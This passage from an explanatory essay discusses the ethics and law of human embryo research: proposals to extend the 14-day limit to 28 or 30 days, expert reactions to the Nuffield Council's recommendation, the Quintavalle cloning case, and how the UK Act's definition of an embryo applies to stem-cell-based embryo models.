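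There are also scientific doubts about extending the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) notes that research on embryos between 7 and 14 days old is still at an early stage. An embryo in a dish may also develop differently from one in a womb. If so, growing it for longer would teach scientists less than they hope.

### From 14 days to 30

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, forbade embryo experiments beyond 14 days until May 2021. It then began to allow them with substantial oversight, provided that national law permits them and the public broadly supports them. The society did not propose a new limit, so nothing in its guidelines ruled out growing an embryo for 8 weeks, or even 38. Greely, who usually favours fewer restrictions on biological research, thought this omission was a serious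 mistake.

He also explained why a new limit is hard to find. He listed ten possible stopping points after day 14, including the first electrical signals of a heartbeat in about week 3, the first neurons in the brain in week 7, and the point when a fetus could survive outside the womb, in about week 21. Only that last point and full term seemed to him both logical and fairly easy to identify, and both were far too late. Another of the ten was the end of week 8, when scientists start calling the embryo a fetus, but hardly anyone would think that a change of name makes an experiment wrong.

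So Greely tentatively proposed 35 days, because he thought scientists could learn much of what they need about later development from embryos that women had miscarried or aborted. Supporters of a 28-day limit use similar reasoning. According to the Nuffield briefing, such tissue is available only from about day 28, and in limited supply, so researchers face a "black box" between days 14 and 28. Someone can support a 28-day limit for this reason without thinking that an embryo acquires moral status on day 29. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* argued for 28 days in 2018, and the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended it in 2023, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates the research in Britain, has also recommended it, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo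 research limit to 28 days* reports.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethics in medicine and biology, changed its position as the science developed. Its 2017 workshop found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from growing embryos for longer, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. On 8 December 2026, after a much larger review, the council recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the early formation of organs. The council hopes this research will make IVF more successful and reduce miscarriages.

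Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, rather than automatically getting all 30 days. The HFEA would approve that limit, monitor it and enforce it as a condition of the licence. A scientist studying a process that finishes on day 19 might therefore have to stop that day.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* collected responses on the same day. The stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed the proposal, as long as oversight is robust. Norah Fogarty, who studies early development at King's College London, said the limit is an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. Fogarty also praised the council for consulting the public, including 110 people at a citizens' summit.

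Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, was much more critical. She said that members of the public knew about the benefits that had persuaded them only because scientists had told them. Scientists had also promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and she thinks those promises look exaggerated decades later. She doubted that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. She suggested that perhaps it was just a symbol of what the public would accept, used to tell people that some things were off limits to scientists when scientists couldn't do them anyway.

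Smajdor's account fits Warnock's remarks about Parliament and consent, but it leaves out the majority's belief that very early embryos didn't count. She is reasonable to doubt the promised benefits, because the people forecasting them want to do the research. If the benefits are smaller than scientists say, the case for allowing research past 14 days is weaker, but that would be just as true if the law had never set a limit.

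The council's report is only a recommendation. Until Parliament amends the Act, a scientist in Cambridge who keeps an embryo until day 20 commits a crime. If Parliament adopts the proposal, she could do the same experiment legally with a licence. The embryo would have the same cells and the same potential, and would be no more able to feel pain. Some of the reasons against the experiment would change, because the HFEA would have examined it and the public would no longer be relying on her to stop at 14 days. But if a couple had donated the embryo on the understanding that scientists would destroy it by day 14, she would still wrong them by keeping it longer without asking.

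### What counts as an embryo?

All these limits apply to embryos, and scientists can now make things that are hard to classify. The British courts faced a version of this problem over cloning. Scientists clone an embryo by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilized egg with that of another cell, so fertilization never happens. But the 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 2001 a campaign group, the ProLife Alliance, argued in court that the Act therefore didn't cover cloned embryos, and that the HFEA had no power to license research on them. The Act did contain a ban meant to prevent cloning, but PET's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that it covered only replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, while the new technique used eggs.

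The High Court agreed with the alliance in November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. This left cloned embryos unregulated, and Parliament hurriedly passed a law against placing one in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision two months later. According to PET's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*, Lord Phillips said that Parliament would certainly have included cloning if it had known about the technique in 1990. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal in March 2003, reasoning that judges should interpret the definition in light of Parliament's purpose, according to *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*.

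The alliance opposed cloning human embryos for research, yet it argued in court that a cloned embryo was not an embryo. These positions were consistent because its lawyers were using the legal sense of the word, while its members objected to what scientists would be creating and destroying. If the Act had fixed the only meaning of "embryo", the alliance's own argument would have implied that there were no cloned embryos to protect.

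Parliament has since removed the reference to fertilization. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines "embryo" as "a live human embryo", apart from certain embryos that mix human and animal material. This definition is circular because it uses the word it is meant to define. It works well enough when people can already recognize an embryo, but it helps little with doubtful cases.

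The 14-day limit is hard to apply to stem-cell-based embryo models because it isn't obvious when to start counting. Scientists grow these models without egg or sperm, from human stem cells that can organize themselves into structures imitating parts of early development. The current text of section 3, *Activities governed by the Act*, counts from the day "the process of creating the embryo began", but a model may start partway through the usual sequence. Aach and colleagues (2017) warned in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* that such structures might develop morally important features without going through the normal stages, in which case a limit based on those stages could miss them.

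The table compares an ordinary embryo with a model on the features that people say matter.

| Feature | IVF embryo on day 5 | Embryo model |
|---|---|---|
| Began with fertilization | Yes | No |
| Could become a person | Perhaps, if a doctor transfers it to a womb | Unproven, and international guidelines forbid transferring one to find out |
| Is a definite individual | Not if it can still form twins | Unclear, since it may skip stages |
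| Can feel pain | No | No, for the models made so far |
| Matters to particular people | Often, to the couple who hoped for a child | Less often, though somebody donated the original cells |
| Is "a live human embryo" under the Act | Yes | Open to dispute |

For the last row, a British judge could follow the House of Lords' approach and ask whether Parliament would have wanted to regulate models. The answer would settle whether scientists need a licence. McKay (2026) reports in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no US law specifies when a model becomes an embryo.

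For people who care most about potential, the difficulty is finding out what a model could become. Chan describes the paradox that scientists can't tell whether a structure is able to develop like an embryo unless they let it develop, which the limit is meant to prevent. Pacholczyk answers that anyone who suspects they might be making a human embryo should stop. This is good advice if a very early embryo matters as much as a child, but if it matters very little, as Warnock's majority thought, the risk of accidentally making one isn't very serious either.

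Chan argues that embryo models should not at present fall under the same rules as embryos, even if the two come to work in similar ways, because the rules reflect embryos' place in society as well as their biology. This may be a sensible way to regulate laboratories, since people have hopes and beliefs about embryos that they don't have about clusters of stem cells. But it would be hard to defend as an account of what scientists may morally do to an embryo or a model. If a model could grow into a baby as readily as an IVF embryo can, anyone who protects embryos for their potential would have the same reason to protect the model.

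Some opponents of embryo research once hoped to avoid the problem through altered nuclear transfer, which Chan describes as a proposal to create embryos that could not develop fully, so that people who valued embryos for their potential could accept experiments on them. Nobody showed that it would work. Even if it had worked, critics could have asked whether scientists had made something that was not an embryo or had made an embryo and disabled it. Parliament could have chosen either description for the purposes of the Act, but critics would still have asked whether disabling it was wrong.
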